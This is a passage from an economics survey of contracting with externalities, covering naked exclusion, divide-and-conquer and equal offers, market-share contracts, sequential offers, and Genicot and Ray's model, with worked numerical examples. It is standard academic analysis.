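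*Potential maximization* predicts that the targets will settle on the outcome with the highest potential. In games with two players and two actions, this is the same as risk dominance, which favours the safer choice for someone who is unsure what the other player will do. If the buyer offers each target a penny, universal acceptance has a potential of −29.95 and universal refusal has a potential of 0, so potential maximization predicts that the buyer will fail. To make the two potentials equal, the buyer must offer 30 in total, which is also the coordinated price.

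Chan's main theorem shows that, under certain conditions on how the targets affect one another, ranked divide-and-conquer offers are optimal for any buyer whose beliefs are at least as pessimistic as potential maximization. Each target will accept such an offer as long as the earlier ones do. In the contract version, coalition-proofness is more pessimistic than potential maximization, because it predicts joint refusal whenever joint refusal is stable. The price of 30 therefore does not require perfectly organised targets. A more optimistic buyer may be able to pay less. Chan gives a game in which ranked offers are suboptimal under every rule for selecting equilibria that is not at least as pessimistic as potential maximization.

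The two predictions do differ on the form of the offers. Under potential maximization, five equal payments of slightly more than 6 would succeed in the running example, at a total cost just over 30, but targets who could agree on a joint refusal would turn them down.

The theorem also implies that the buyer should pay the targets with the lowest weights first. Suppose the five targets in the contract version lose 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 instead of 10 each. The weights are then proportional to the losses, and the buyer pays the first three in full, for a total of 24. The group still loses 50, but the differences between its members' losses have reduced the price from 30. When the weights are equal, the order of payment doesn't affect the total, which Chan traces to a lemma in Segal's 2003 paper. Identical targets therefore cannot tell beforehand which of them the buyer will pay.

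### What a rule of equal offers achieves

These prices suggest that helping the targets coordinate, or forbidding the buyer from making them different offers, would protect them. The table shows the price of success in the contract version under each combination of these measures.

| | Each target signs because it expects the others to | Targets can agree to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer may make different offers | Almost 0 | 30 |
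| Buyer must make equal offers | Almost 0 | 50 |

An equal-offer rule alone does not protect targets who fail to coordinate, because the buyer can satisfy it by offering everyone a penny. Once the targets can refuse together, the buyer can profit only by paying some of them well and leaving out the rest, which the rule forbids. With both protections, the price equals the group's whole loss of 50, so the buyer goes ahead only if success is worth more than 50 to it, as it would if one person owned everything at stake.

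In 2003, Segal examined both restrictions, on steering the targets and on discriminating between them, in more general terms. Both reduce total trade if targets become more eager to trade as others trade more, but have little or no effect if targets become less eager. Segal also found that both restrictions typically reduce inefficiency.

The protection is weaker when the targets' losses differ. Suppose the losses are 2, 4, 6, 18 and 20, again a total of 50. An equal offer of slightly more than 6 wins over the first three targets whatever the others do. The last two will then suffer their losses in any case, so they take the money as well. The buyer pays about 30 for something worth 40, and no joint refusal can stop the purchase. Requiring equal offers only raises the price, since different offers would have cost about 12. Segal and Whinston's result that equal offers always fail applies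 to identical targets.

A buyer might also comply with the rule but defeat its purpose. In the original example, it could invite everyone to sign for slightly more than 10, but announce that it will accept only three signatures and draw lots if more apply. A target who expects fewer than three others to apply gains by applying, and one who expects three or more will suffer the loss anyway, so may as well try for the compensation. Everyone therefore applies, and the buyer pays about 30. An effective rule would also have to forbid limits on the number of acceptances.

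A principal can also make payments depend on everyone's choices. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2026) designs bonuses for a team in which each member publicly chooses between two messages, "collaborate" and "monopolize". The combination of messages determines what each member receives if the team succeeds. Repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies leaves full effort as the only outcome, and the scheme achieves the lowest possible cost without discriminatory bonuses. Yuan studies joint work rather than the purchase of harmful consent, but the result suggests that a principal may not need unequal terms to get everyone to act.

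### Contracts that leave the signers something to lose

The proof that equal offers fail also assumes that a target who has signed is unaffected by what the others do. Without this assumption, equal offers can succeed even against identical targets who coordinate. In the two-target game, paying each target slightly more than 6 makes accepting the better choice whatever the other does. The buyer pays just over 12 in total and the targets lose 20, because each signature also harms the other target who signed.

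*Naked exclusion with minimum-share requirements* (Chen and Shaffer, 2014) describes a realistic contract with this property, in which customers promise to make at least a minimum share of their purchases from the monopolist. These contracts can be profitable even when customers coordinate and exclusive dealing is unprofitable, and they raise the average price that customers pay. *Market-Share Contracts, Exclusive Dealing, and the Integer Problem* (Chen and Shaffer, 2018) explains the mechanism with a model in which nobody knows the rival's entry cost when the customers decide. Each additional commitment then makes entry less likely, and no single signature is known to be decisive.

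Suppose five customers each want one unit, which is worth 10 more to them than it costs the monopolist to make. If the rival enters, competition pushes the price down to the monopolist's cost and each customer keeps the whole 10. If the rival stays out, the monopolist charges the full value and the customers keep nothing. Assume the probability of entry equals the share of the market still uncommitted. The monopolist offers all five customers the same contract, which requires each to buy at least half a unit from it at the full-value price.

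If all five customers refuse, entry is certain and each keeps 10. A customer who signs alone commits half a unit, a tenth of the market, which lowers the probability of entry to 90%. The customer's other half-unit then yields an expected 4.50, so a payment of 5.50 brings the total back to 10. A customer needs less if others also sign, for example 5.00 if one other does. A payment slightly above 5.50 therefore makes signing the better choice whatever the others do.

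All five customers sign, and the probability of entry falls to 50%. Each customer has received 5.50 and now expects 2.50 from the uncommitted half-unit, a total of 8 instead of 10. The monopolist pays 27.50, earns 25 on the committed purchases and expects 12.50 on the rest, for a profit of 10. The table compares this outcome with exclusive contracts in the same market.

| Contract | Offered to | Payment per signer | Probability of entry | Monopolist's expected profit |
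|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | All five | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Exclusive | Two of the five | 10 | 60% | 12 |
| Half of purchases | All five | 5.50 | 50% | 10 |

A ban on discriminatory offers would make exclusive contracts unprofitable here, but the monopolist could switch to half-contracts and keep 10 of its 12. Exclusive contracts profit only from customers who did not sign, while market-share contracts can also profit from the signers, because the monopolist compensates each signer only for the harm its own signature does to it, not for the harm from the other four signatures. Chen and Shaffer describe the customers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is why the ability to coordinate does not protect the customers.

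The extra profit from signers depends on two assumptions. The number of signatures needed to keep the rival out must be uncertain, and the monopolist must be able to commit to its price in advance. Without that commitment, it would raise the price of the committed units after entry, and signers would gain nothing from the rival's arrival.

When the monopolist is free to choose whom to approach, tying up a given part of the market costs more with market-share contracts than with exclusive contracts, because each signer demands compensation for the effect of its signature on its own uncommitted purchases. But market-share contracts let the monopolist choose more precisely how much of the market to tie up. With four equal customers and an ideal target of 60%, exclusive contracts can cover 50% or 75% but not 60%, whereas a 60% requirement for all four customers, or an 80% requirement for three,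 covers exactly 60%. Chen and Shaffer call this difficulty with exclusive contracts the integer problem. Exclusive contracts are always more profitable unless this problem arises. When it does, either kind can be more profitable, and market-share contracts can do more harm to welfare.

In their model, some exclusionary contract is profitable unless a single customer is always enough to support the rival's entry. Coordinated customers therefore look much weaker than in Segal and Whinston's model, where the seller in the 100-customer example gave up if it needed 72 signatures. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that each customer buys one unit at any price up to its full value. A high price then prevents no trades, so the monopolist gains exactly what the customer loses and can afford to compensate almost everyone in full.

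## Offers made one at a time: how joint refusal loses its force

Targets who can refuse together are well protected when they all answer at once. If the buyer approaches them one at a time, it can react to each refusal before making its next offer, and the targets can foresee how it will react. Segal and Whinston showed that the price can then fall back to zero, and an agreement to refuse does little to prevent it.

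Their sequential model uses the same market as the last section, where the buyer gains π per target if it succeeds and each target loses x\*. The buyer goes to the targets in turn and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each target sees the earlier answers and cannot change its own. After the last answer, the rival decides whether to enter.

In the paper's example, the buyer needs N\* = 94 of N = 100 targets, with π = 10 and x\* = 14. If the buyer made all its offers at once, coordinated targets would cost it 94 × 14 = 1,316, more than the 1,000 that success is worth, so they would be safe. If the buyer approaches them one at a time, they all sign without being paid.

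### When it pays to finish

Suppose the buyer already holds S signatures. It earns π from each signed target whether or not the rival enters, and it cannot recover the money it has already paid, so neither amount affects its decision to go on. Success would bring an extra π from each of the N − S targets who have not signed. If so many have refused that the buyer needs everyone who is left, each remaining target is pivotal and demands x\*. The buyer then carries on only if

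(N − S)π ≥ (N\* − S)x\*.

Each new signature lowers the left side by π and the right side by x\*, which is larger, so the condition becomes easier to meet as signatures accumulate. With no signatures, the buyer in the example would have to pay 1,316 to gain 1,000. With 79 signatures, it needs 15 more, which cost 210, and success brings 210 from the 21 targets who have not signed. Assuming it goes ahead when it would just break even, the buyer would complete the purchase at this point, even though it was not worth starting.

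### Working backwards

The buyer can still succeed after six refusals but not after seven, which would leave at most 93 signatures. The solution starts from the sixth refusal and works back to the first offer.

1. *After six refusals*, the buyer needs every remaining target. As just calculated, it finishes only if it already holds at least 79 signatures.
2. *After five refusals*, a target who sees 79 or more signatures knows that the buyer would succeed even after a sixth refusal, so it signs for nothing. A target who sees fewer is pivotal and demands 14. The buyer must therefore pay in full until it holds 79 signatures, after which the rest are free. This is worthwhile if it already has 27, because 52 payments cost 728 and success brings 730. With 26, it would pay 742 for 740.
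3. *After four refusals*, the buyer has to pay in full only until it holds 27 signatures. Even if it starts with none, this costs 378 for a gain of 1,000, so it succeeds.
4. *After three refusals or fewer*, one more refusal still leaves the buyer in a position from which it will succeed. No target is pivotal, so each signs for nothing.

| Refusals so far | Signatures the buyer must already hold to succeed |
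|---|---|
| 7 | 94 |
| 6 | 79 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 4 or fewer | 0 |

The first target faces the bottom row of the table and signs. The next does the same, and the buyer collects all the signatures it needs without paying anyone. Each target gives up 14 because it correctly expects the buyer to succeed anyway.

### The general rule

The same steps work for any numbers. Let S₀ = N\*, the number of signatures the buyer must hold when it has no more targets to ask. Each further threshold applies when there has been one refusal fewer, and comes from the one before it:

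Sₖ₊₁ = (Sₖx\* − Nπ) / (x\* − π), rounded up to a whole number.

This is the condition for finishing with N\* replaced by Sₖ, because the buyer needs to pay in full only until it reaches Sₖ. In the example, the formula gives 94, 79, 27 and then a negative number.

Under Segal and Whinston's Proposition 4, the buyer succeeds if the threshold for no refusals is zero or less. It pays nothing if the threshold for one refusal is also zero or less. Otherwise, it first pays x\* to as many targets as the one-refusal threshold requires, then signs the rest for nothing. For example, suppose the buyer earns 11 per target and needs 98 signatures. The thresholds are 98, 91 and 58 after three, two and one refusals, and below zero after none. The buyer pays 58 targets x\* each, for a total of 812, and the others sign for nothing. If coordinated targets had answered all at once, the buyer would have had to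 pay 1,372, more than the 1,100 that success is worth.

In their original 1991 analysis, Rasmusen and colleagues applied the induction only to the cases where the buyer can tolerate no more refusals or just one more. They concluded that the first customers can safely refuse if the buyer would fail with no signatures and room for one more refusal. In the 94-of-100 example, the buyer reaches that position after five straight refusals, and it would then have to pay 79 targets a total of 1,106 for a gain of 1,000. Their rule therefore predicts that nobody signs, but it leaves out the position after four refusals, from which the buyer can succeed for 378.

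### Why many small targets are worse off

It follows from the proposition that exclusion is free if each target is a small enough part of the market. The reason lies in how N − Sₖ, the number of signatures by which the buyer can fall short of the whole group at each stage, grows. Apart from rounding, the recursion multiplies this number by x\*/(x\* − π) at every step. In the example the multiplier is 14/4 = 3.5, so the number goes from 6 to 21 to about 73, and then exceeds 100, at which point the buyer needs no prior signatures.

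The number of steps required depends on the share of signatures the buyer needs and on the ratio of its gain to the harm, not on the number of targets. But if the required share stays the same, the buyer can tolerate more refusals in a larger group, and it can take one step for each refusal it can tolerate. With enough targets, the thresholds always reach zero before the buyer reaches that limit.

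If the buyer needs 98 of the 100 targets, for example, the thresholds after three, two, one and no refusals are 98, 93, 76 and 16. The buyer starts with no signatures, which is fewer than 16, so it fails. If each target is split into two, each losing 7 and worth 5 to the buyer, the buyer needs 196 of 200. The thresholds after five, four, three and two refusals are then 196, 186, 151 and 29, and after one refusal the threshold is below zero, so the buyer succeeds without paying anything. The split doesn't change the total harm, the total gain, the required share or the coordinated price for simultaneous offers, which is still 1,372.

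The buyer's gain can also be very small compared with the harm. If the buyer earns 1 per target, each target loses 10 and the buyer needs 51 of 100 targets, the thresholds fall to zero after seven steps, and the buyer can be refused 49 times and still get its majority. It pays nothing and gains 100, while the group loses 1,000. With simultaneous offers, coordinated targets would have charged 510.

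### What a joint refusal achieves

As Rasmusen and colleagues noted, the sequential game has a unique outcome because each target sees what has happened and need not guess. Talking therefore cannot steer the targets to a better equilibrium. In their 2000 reply, however, Rasmusen and colleagues still listed the victims' inability to coordinate as a condition for profitable exclusion, which is too strong when offers are made one at a time.

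Suppose all 100 targets agree to refuse, and the first four do. The buyer now has no signatures and two refusals to spare, but one more refusal would stop it, because it would then have to pay 1,106 for a gain of 1,000. The fifth target is therefore pivotal, and the buyer offers it 14 plus a little extra. The target gets slightly more than 0 by breaking the agreement and 0 by keeping it, so it signs. The next 26 targets sign for the same reason. The buyer then holds 27 signatures, and nobody after that is pivotal.

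| Target's place in the queue | Answer | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Refuse | 0 | −14 |
| 5 to 31 | Accept | 14 | 0 |
| 32 to 100 | Accept | 0 | −14 |

The four refusals have raised the price from nothing to 378, but all of that money goes to targets who had promised to refuse and then accepted. The four who refused lose 14 each, as they would have if they had signed for nothing. If the buyer had offered them a penny, refusing would have lost them that too. The later targets also gain nothing, because the 27 acceptances have made their refusals useless.

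The first four would gain from refusing only if they could count on a fifth refusal. In that case the buyer would give up, and the 100 targets would avoid a combined loss of 1,400. But the buyer can always make accepting slightly better for the fifth target than refusing, whatever that target promised. The plan to refuse together therefore fails the test of coalition-proofness for games with stages. A penalty for accepting or an enforceable promise from the others to share what they save could change the fifth target's choice, but both require a binding agreement.

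It makes no difference which targets refuse first, since they are identical. Recruiting more members wouldn't help either, because the agreement already covers everyone. It breaks down at the first point where one more refusal would matter.

### Where the timing of the offers decides the outcome

When the buyer makes all its offers at once, coordination protects these targets if the buyer needs at least 72 signatures. Making the offers one at a time removes that protection if the buyer needs no more than 97, and the targets then sign for nothing.

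| Signatures needed | Coordinated price, all at once | Price in turn | Opening refusals that would stop the buyer | What the buyer pays if one fewer refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 994 | 0 | 30 | 994 |
| 72 | 1,008 (no deal) | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 90 | 1,260 (no deal) | 0 | 10 | 910 |
| 94 | 1,316 (no deal) | 0 | 5 | 378 |
| 97 | 1,358 (no deal) | 0 | 2 | 910 |
| 98 | 1,372 (no deal) | No deal | – | – |

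In the row for 97, two refusals at the start would save all 100 targets, so the targets would not need to organise a large group. But if the first target refuses, the buyer will pay the second and the 64 after it in full, for a total of 910. Knowing this, the first target has nothing to gain by refusing. At 98, the buyer could not afford the payments that would follow a refusal, so no target signs.

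The thresholds fall even faster for a buyer who earns nothing from its signatures unless it succeeds, as with votes for a measure. The whole 1,000 then depends on success at every stage, and the thresholds in the 94-of-100 example are 94, then 23, then below zero.

### What the buyer has to control

The result holds only if acceptances are public. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that if customers answer in turn without knowing their place in the order or what earlier customers did, the analysis is the same as for simultaneous offers. A target who cannot see 79 signatures has no evidence that refusing would be useless. Joint refusal then becomes effective again, and the buyer in the example again faces a price of 1,316.

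Acceptances must also be permanent. If targets could cancel until the last one had answered, early signatures would give the buyer no lead, and the whole group would in effect decide together at the deadline. The buyer must control the order of the offers, so that the targets cannot insist on answering as a group. Finally, the targets must know the numbers and trust one another to reason correctly through a long chain of hypothetical refusals, which is a lot to expect of real people.

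The timing of payment also matters. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) models a leader who needs votes from a committee and approaches its members one at a time. If she promises payments that fall due only when the policy passes, a vote costs her almost nothing. If she pays up front, a vote can cost much more, yet she is better off. The condition under which she finishes buying the votes suggests that this is because promised payments reduce what she gains from success, while money already spent no longer affects whether she should continue. A leader who has paid up front is therefore more likely to complete the purchase.

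In the model, refusals are as final as acceptances, which can protect the targets. The buyer can succeed only if there are few refusals, and a refusal counts towards that limit only if it is final. In the example where the buyer needs 98 signatures, it fails if it can go through the group only once. But if it already held 16 signatures, a fresh round of offers to everyone else would succeed. With a second round available, the first therefore has to produce only 16 signatures, so most targets in it are easy to replace. Repeated approaches also raise the question of how long targets can hold out and how much the delay hurts each side, which Genicot and Ray's model covers.

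### Targets of different sizes

Segal and Whinston's targets are all alike. In *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, Chen and Zápal (2022) let them differ in size, so that a target twice as large brings the buyer twice the profit and suffers twice the loss. The buyer succeeds if the combined size of the targets who sign reaches a required total. If a target is so large that the rival would enter to serve it alone, it is a *veto target*, because the buyer cannot succeed without it.

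If there is no veto target and the buyer's gain per unit is high enough, the buyer again shuts out the rival without paying any of the targets. If there is a veto target and the gain is high, every other target signs without being paid, but the veto target does not sign and the rival still enters.

For example, a market has two targets, a small one of size 1 and a large one of size 2. The buyer gains 10 per unit, the targets lose 14 per unit, and the buyer cannot succeed without the large target.

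1. If the small target refuses, the buyer can pay the large one 28 and earn 30 from the whole market. It will do so, and the small target will lose 14 anyway.
2. The small target therefore signs for nothing, which gives the buyer 10.
3. The large target would still cost 28, but it would now bring in only 20 more. The buyer stops, and the rival enters.

The small target is bound to pay the monopoly price in a market where the rival sells for less. It signed because refusing would have led the buyer to shut the rival out. A promise by the large target to turn the buyer down would not help the small one, because the large target would still accept an offer of slightly more than 28.

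Sequential offers do less harm than simultaneous ones in this example. If the buyer approached both targets at once, it would pay the large one 28, sign the small one for nothing and keep the rival out, for a profit of 2. By making its offers in turn, it earns 10. The rival is better off because it enters, and neither target is worse off. Chen and Zápal prove that the rival always enters under sequential offers when there is only one set of targets that can exclude it and in which every member is needed. If exclusion would have been profitable with simultaneous offers, approaching the targets in turn leaves nobody worse off. With identical targets, by contrast, sequential offers can only make exclusion easier.

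For the same reason, a larger gain can make exclusion less likely. Take targets of sizes 2, 2 and 5, a required total of 6 and a loss of 14 per unit. At a gain of 9 per unit, the buyer pays the large target 70, signs a small one for nothing and shuts out the rival, for a profit of 11. At a gain of 13, the same approach would earn it 47, but it can now sign both small targets for nothing and earn 52 without signing the large one. Chen and Zápal conclude that a court or regulator concerned with efficiency cannot look only at whether a rival was kept out, because the contracts can do harm even when the rival enters.

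#### Refusals that help the buyer

When targets differ, one target's refusal can also weaken another's position. Suppose the sizes are 5, 5 and 6, the required total is 6, the loss is 14 per unit and the gain is 6 per unit. The buyer can succeed with the large target alone or with both small ones. It first offers one small target nothing, expecting a refusal. If the other small target also refused, the buyer would pay the large one 84 and earn 96 from the whole market. The second small target therefore signs for nothing. The buyer then stops with a profit of 30, because the large target would cost 84 and bring in only 66 more. The first small target avoids the loss, but its refusal left the second unable to protect itself by refusing.

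If the gain is 7 per unit instead, the buyer pays one small target its full 70, and the large target then signs without payment because it knows that if it refused, the buyer would pay the other small target 70 to gain 77. The buyer makes 42, compared with 28 if it had paid the large target in full.

Chen and Zápal suggest that their model can explain why firms' offers sometimes fail in practice. They mention the Norwegian postal company Posten Norge, which sought exclusive rights to offer postal services in retailers' shops but failed to reach agreement with some retailers. The case is consistent with the model, but ordinary disagreements over price could also have caused the refusals.

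#### A bloc that answers as one

In their model, some targets can gain a veto by combining. In the 94-of-100 example, suppose seven targets form an association that gives a single answer for all of them. The buyer can get at most 93 signatures without the association, so the association is a veto target and its full price is 98.

Paying the association that price is worthwhile for the buyer only after three of the other targets have refused. With three refusals and the remaining 90 signed, the association and the refusers are worth 100 to the buyer. With two refusals and 91 signed, they are worth 90, and the buyer would leave the association alone. The first two targets can therefore refuse safely. Any target approached after them knows that a third refusal would lead the buyer to pay the association and shut out the rival, so it signs for nothing.

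The association and the first two refusers get the competitive price, and the buyer earns 910 from the 91 targets it has signed. Without the association, all 100 targets would have paid the monopoly price. Seven targets who answer jointly can therefore protect themselves and bring the rival into the market, but almost all the others still sign without being paid.

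## Genicot and Ray: coordinated agents who still give way

In Segal and Whinston's sequential model, the buyer asks each target once and shuts out the rival only if it collects enough signatures. In Genicot and Ray's model, every signature makes the remaining targets worse off. The buyer can ask several targets together or one by one, and in one version it can return to targets who have refused. Genicot and Ray assume away coordination failure, so targets never sign merely because each expects the others to, but most targets still end up on poor terms.

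### The model

One buyer offers contracts to several targets. A target who is not under contract is a *free agent*, and its income, called its *outside option*, rises with the number of free agents. For instance, suppose the buyer is a landlord and the targets are farmers in a village. A bank might keep a branch there only while enough farmers are free to borrow from it, so each farmer who signs with the landlord makes borrowing harder for the others.

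Genicot (2006), in *Research Statement*, names employers, landlords and lenders as possible buyers. The model builds on her earlier work on bonded labour, in which landlords deliberately reduce labourers' access to credit until servitude is the labourers' best remaining option. The labourers accept voluntarily, but she argues that this can still be exploitation because the landlord made their alternatives worse.

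### Three targets

This example, which is not from Genicot and Ray's paper, shows how the buyer succeeds. There are three targets. Each free target earns 10 per period if all three are free, 6 if two are free, and 2 if it is the only one. A target who signs gives up this income for good and receives only the buyer's payment. The buyer earns 7 per period from each target it signs. Buying all three is wasteful because the buyer would earn 21 per period from them, while they would earn 30 in total if they stayed free.

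Suppose the buyer makes all its offers at once. Targets who each expect the others to sign will accept 2, for a total of 6. If they can refuse together, the buyer has to pay the coordinated price of 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. Compensating everyone in full would cost 30. (Each payment has to be very slightly higher than the figure given, which the totals ignore.)

Now suppose the buyer asks the targets one at a time and can ask each only once. The solution again works backwards:

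1. If the first two targets have refused, the third demands 10, because refusing would leave all three free. The buyer will not pay 10 for something worth 7.
2. If only the first has refused, the second can stop the purchase by refusing too, so it also demands 10. The third would then demand 6. The buyer would have to pay 16 to gain 14, so it gives up.
3. The first target can therefore keep all three free by refusing, and the buyer has to pay it 10.
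4. After the first has signed, a refusal by the second no longer stops the buyer, which would pay the third 6 and still gain 1. The second would end up as the only free agent, with an income of 2, so it signs for 2. The third then does the same.

| How the buyer proceeds | Payments | Total | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, each target expects the others to sign | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 15 |
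| One at a time, one offer each | 10 + 2 + 2 | 14 | 7 |
| All at once, targets can refuse together | 10 + 6 + 2 | 18 | 3 |
| All at once, full compensation | 10 + 10 + 10 | 30 | No deal |

### Two phases

The payments of 10, 2 and 2 follow the pattern of Genicot and Ray's first main result. When the buyer can approach each target only once, there is a unique equilibrium with two phases. The buyer first makes simultaneous offers to several targets, on good terms that vary from target to target. It must then approach the others one at a time, and its offers drop abruptly to near the lowest of all the outside options.

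In the example, the price drops from 10 to 2 after one target signs, and no target is paid 6, although each outside option is only 4 below the one before it. The first target's price is 10, what it would earn if everyone stayed free, because its refusal would save the whole group. Once the first target has signed, the second target's refusal would save nobody, so its price is 2, what it would earn alone.

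The example also shows why the later offers have to come one at a time. If the buyer offered 2 to both remaining targets at once, they could refuse together and earn 6 each, and neither would gain by being the only one to accept. The buyer would have to pay 6 + 2 to overcome their joint refusal, instead of 2 + 2.

Genicot and Ray's later offers are slightly above the lowest outside option, and a delay between offers would explain the gap. Suppose the buyer approaches one target per period and the targets value income in the next period at a fraction δ, the *discount factor*, of the same income now. If the second target refuses, it earns 6 until the third signs and 2 from then on. Its discounted average income is then 6(1 − δ) + 2δ. With δ = 0.95, the buyer has to offer 2.2.

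### What fixes the size of the first group

The buyer needs to pay well until it has enough signatures that one more refusal would not make it give up. That number depends on how much the buyer earns from each target and how quickly the targets' outside options fall.

Suppose there are ten targets, and each free target earns an amount equal to the number still free: 10 if all ten are free, 9 if nine are, and so on down to 1. The buyer earns 4.2 from each target it signs. If it makes all its offers at once and the targets can refuse together, it has to pay 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 to sign all ten. They are worth only 42 to it, so there is no deal.

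Asking the targets one at a time changes this, because the buyer's response to a refusal depends on how many targets it has left to ask. After four refusals, none of the remaining targets would sign for 4.2 or less. Working backwards from that point gives the following limits.

| Refusals so far | The buyer finishes if it has no more than this many targets left to ask |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
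| 1 | 7 |

After one refusal with seven targets left, for example, the buyer would pay 8, 7 and 6 to the next three and 2 to each of the last four. The total of 29 is less than the 29.4 that seven targets are worth, so the buyer goes ahead. With eight left, it would first have to pay another 9. The total of 38 exceeds the 33.6 that eight targets are worth, so it gives up.

If the first target refuses, nine are left, too many for the buyer to sign. The buyer would give up and all ten would stay free, so the first target can demand 10. If the first signs and the second refuses, eight are left, still too many, so the second can demand 9. If the third refuses after two signatures, the buyer would sign the remaining seven and leave the third alone with an income of 1. The third therefore accepts 1, and so does everyone after it.

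| Target | Payment | Income if all ten stayed free |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 10 |
| Third to tenth | 1 each | 10 each |
| Total | 27 | 100 |

The buyer earns 42 and keeps 15. It can make the offers of 10 and 9 at the same time, because the target offered 10 will sign regardless of what the other does, and the other will then sign for 9. This costs no more than making the offers one after the other, and it saves time.

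When Segal and Whinston's buyer needs some signatures at full price, it pays those early targets the same amount, because each would avoid the same loss if the buyer failed. Here the price falls with each signature, from 10 to 9, because each signature reduces what the remaining targets could earn by staying free.

A buyer with more to gain can pay less. If each target is worth 5.2 instead of 4.2, the buyer would finish even if the first target refused, so there is no first group and all ten sign for 1 each. The total falls from 27 to 10. If each target is worth only 3.2, the buyer would have to pay 49 to gain 32, so the targets stay free.

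### When the buyer can come back

In the other version of the model, the buyer can repeatedly approach a target that has refused. Genicot and Ray find many equilibria. In some, the targets can hold the buyer off for a while, which benefits them because they earn the full outside option until they sign. But in every equilibrium they give way in finite time.

Two further results seem to conflict at first. As the discount factor approaches 1, so that the targets hardly mind waiting, the longest possible delay grows without limit. Yet the targets' payoff stays below what they would earn if they remained free forever, by an amount that does not shrink to zero. The payoff here is *discount-normalised*, meaning that it is a weighted average of income per period:

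(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …),

where x₀ is income now, x₁ is income in the next period, and so on. A target who earns 10 in every period has a normalised payoff of 10, whatever the discount factor.

The three-target illustration shows how both results can hold. The buyer can always finish at once by offering slightly more than 10, 6 and 2. A target offered more than 10 forever cannot do better by refusing, because 10 is the most a free agent can ever earn. Once that target signs, neither of the others can earn more than 6 by refusing, so the one offered more than 6 signs. The last target is then alone and signs for slightly more than 2. The buyer can therefore count on a profit of almost 3 per period, whatever the targets have agreed among themselves.

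The four parties together never have more than 30 in any period, and the buyer will not accept a normalised payoff much below 3. The targets can therefore get at most about 27 in total, or 9 each on average, however patient they are.

It also limits the delay. No target will sign for less than 2, so the buyer can never earn more than 15 per period. A buyer who waits T periods for this best deal gets 15δᵀ, and it will wait only if that is at least as good as 3 now, so δᵀ must be at least one-fifth.

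| Discount factor | Longest delay the buyer could accept, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 160 |
| 0.999 | 1,608 |

The number of periods grows without limit, but the parties discount each period less. The time before signing never accounts for more than four-fifths of the weight in the average. If the periods get shorter while the annual interest rate stays the same, the longest delay in years barely changes.

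A delay can last only if the buyer expects early offers to fail and later ones to be cheaper. This could happen, for example, if each target expects refusing an early offer to bring it the best terms next time. The buyer would then have to pay the full 18 to finish now, and might prefer to wait. Such expectations are hard to determine, which helps explain why there are so many equilibria.

The example also depends on a buyer who can afford the coordinated price. If each target were worth 5 to the buyer instead of 7, the purchase would be worth only 15, but the buyer would have to pay 18 to be sure of completing it. The targets could then hold out indefinitely.

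### Who benefits from coordination

The targets never fail to coordinate in this model, though the paper's subtitle, *How Things Fall Apart*, might suggest that their solidarity breaks down. In *Principal-Agent Relationships*, a summary of his work, Ray says that the targets cannot resist an "invasion" by the buyer and hold on to their best payoff. Genicot describes their resistance as limited: a few targets may get relatively high offers, or the group may refuse for a limited time, but most eventually sign for much less than they would earn if everyone stayed free.

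In the ten-target illustration, the targets would receive 10 in total if each signed because it expected the others to sign. Coordination raises the total to 27 when the buyer asks each target once. The first target gets 9 of the extra 17 and the second gets 8. The other eight get 1 each in both cases. The group gives up an income of 100 in return for 27, so it still loses 73.

The buyer's total payment and the terms the first few members get are therefore poor guides to how well a group is protected. A buyer that expected to get the remaining members cheaply would offer generous early contracts. People are most likely to misjudge the group's protection early on, when they have seen only those contracts.

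### Other models of contracting over time

The buyer also contracts in steps in Bloch and Gomes's *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004), but the targets fare differently. One application in the paper is a many-period version of Segal's general model. In each period the buyer can sign more targets, then decides whether to keep negotiating or to trade with those it has signed. Trade is permanent. As in Segal's model, the buyer has all the bargaining power and the targets cannot contract among themselves.

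If trade benefits outsiders, the buyer signs everyone in one step. If trade harms outsiders, it signs them in two. It begins with a group S chosen so that the threat of trading with that group extracts as much as possible from each target left out. Let v(S) be what the buyer and its signed targets earn together if they trade, and V what all the parties can earn together. The buyer then chooses S to maximise

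(v(S) − V) / (number of targets outside S),

and this maximum is what every target pays, including those in S.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that there are three targets, and that trade with any one of them earns the buyer 2.5 but costs each of the three targets 1. Trading with all three would earn 7.5 and cost the targets 9, so the four parties together would choose not to trade, and V is 0. If the buyer has signed one target, trade earns the two of them together 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, or 0.75 for each of the two outsiders. If it has signed two, trade earns the buyer and those two targets 5 − 4 = 1, or 1 for the one outsider. The buyer therefore signs two targets and then the third, and each of them pays it 1.

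Nobody trades in the end, so there is no waste, but the buyer still collects 3 because the threat of a harmful trade is enough to make the targets pay to be left alone. Every target pays the same, so none gets the good terms that Genicot and Ray's first group gets. Bloch and Gomes note that Genicot and Ray also found contracting in several steps, in a different dynamic framework.

Bloch and Gomes also explicitly exclude coordination failure. In their general model, players choose simultaneously whether to leave the negotiations. Suppose two players could each collect a small sum by leaving, but would share a larger one if both stayed. Both leaving is still an equilibrium, because neither can reach an agreement alone. They rule it out by considering only equilibria in which every player stays with at least some fixed probability, however small. If players are patient and what each gets by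 leaving doesn't depend on the others' actions, all the remaining equilibria are close to efficient.

This result can fail when the value of leaving depends on what the others do. In one of their examples, three players can share 10 if they all agree. Once two of them have formed a pair, they get 9 if only they leave, and the third player gets 2 if only that player leaves, but each side loses 1 if both leave at once. Each side then leaves with some probability, and together they expect only about 9 of the 10. Bloch and Gomes find the same problem among firms that can merge before entering a market with room for only one firm.

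Gomes (2005), in *Multilateral Contracting with Externalities*, lets parties renegotiate their contracts over time. If a contract among everyone is efficient, the parties reach it in a finite number of rounds without bargaining delays, and the outcome becomes efficient as they become more patient. If that contract is inefficient, delays arise when contracts benefit outsiders, and some waste can remain even when bargaining has almost no frictions.

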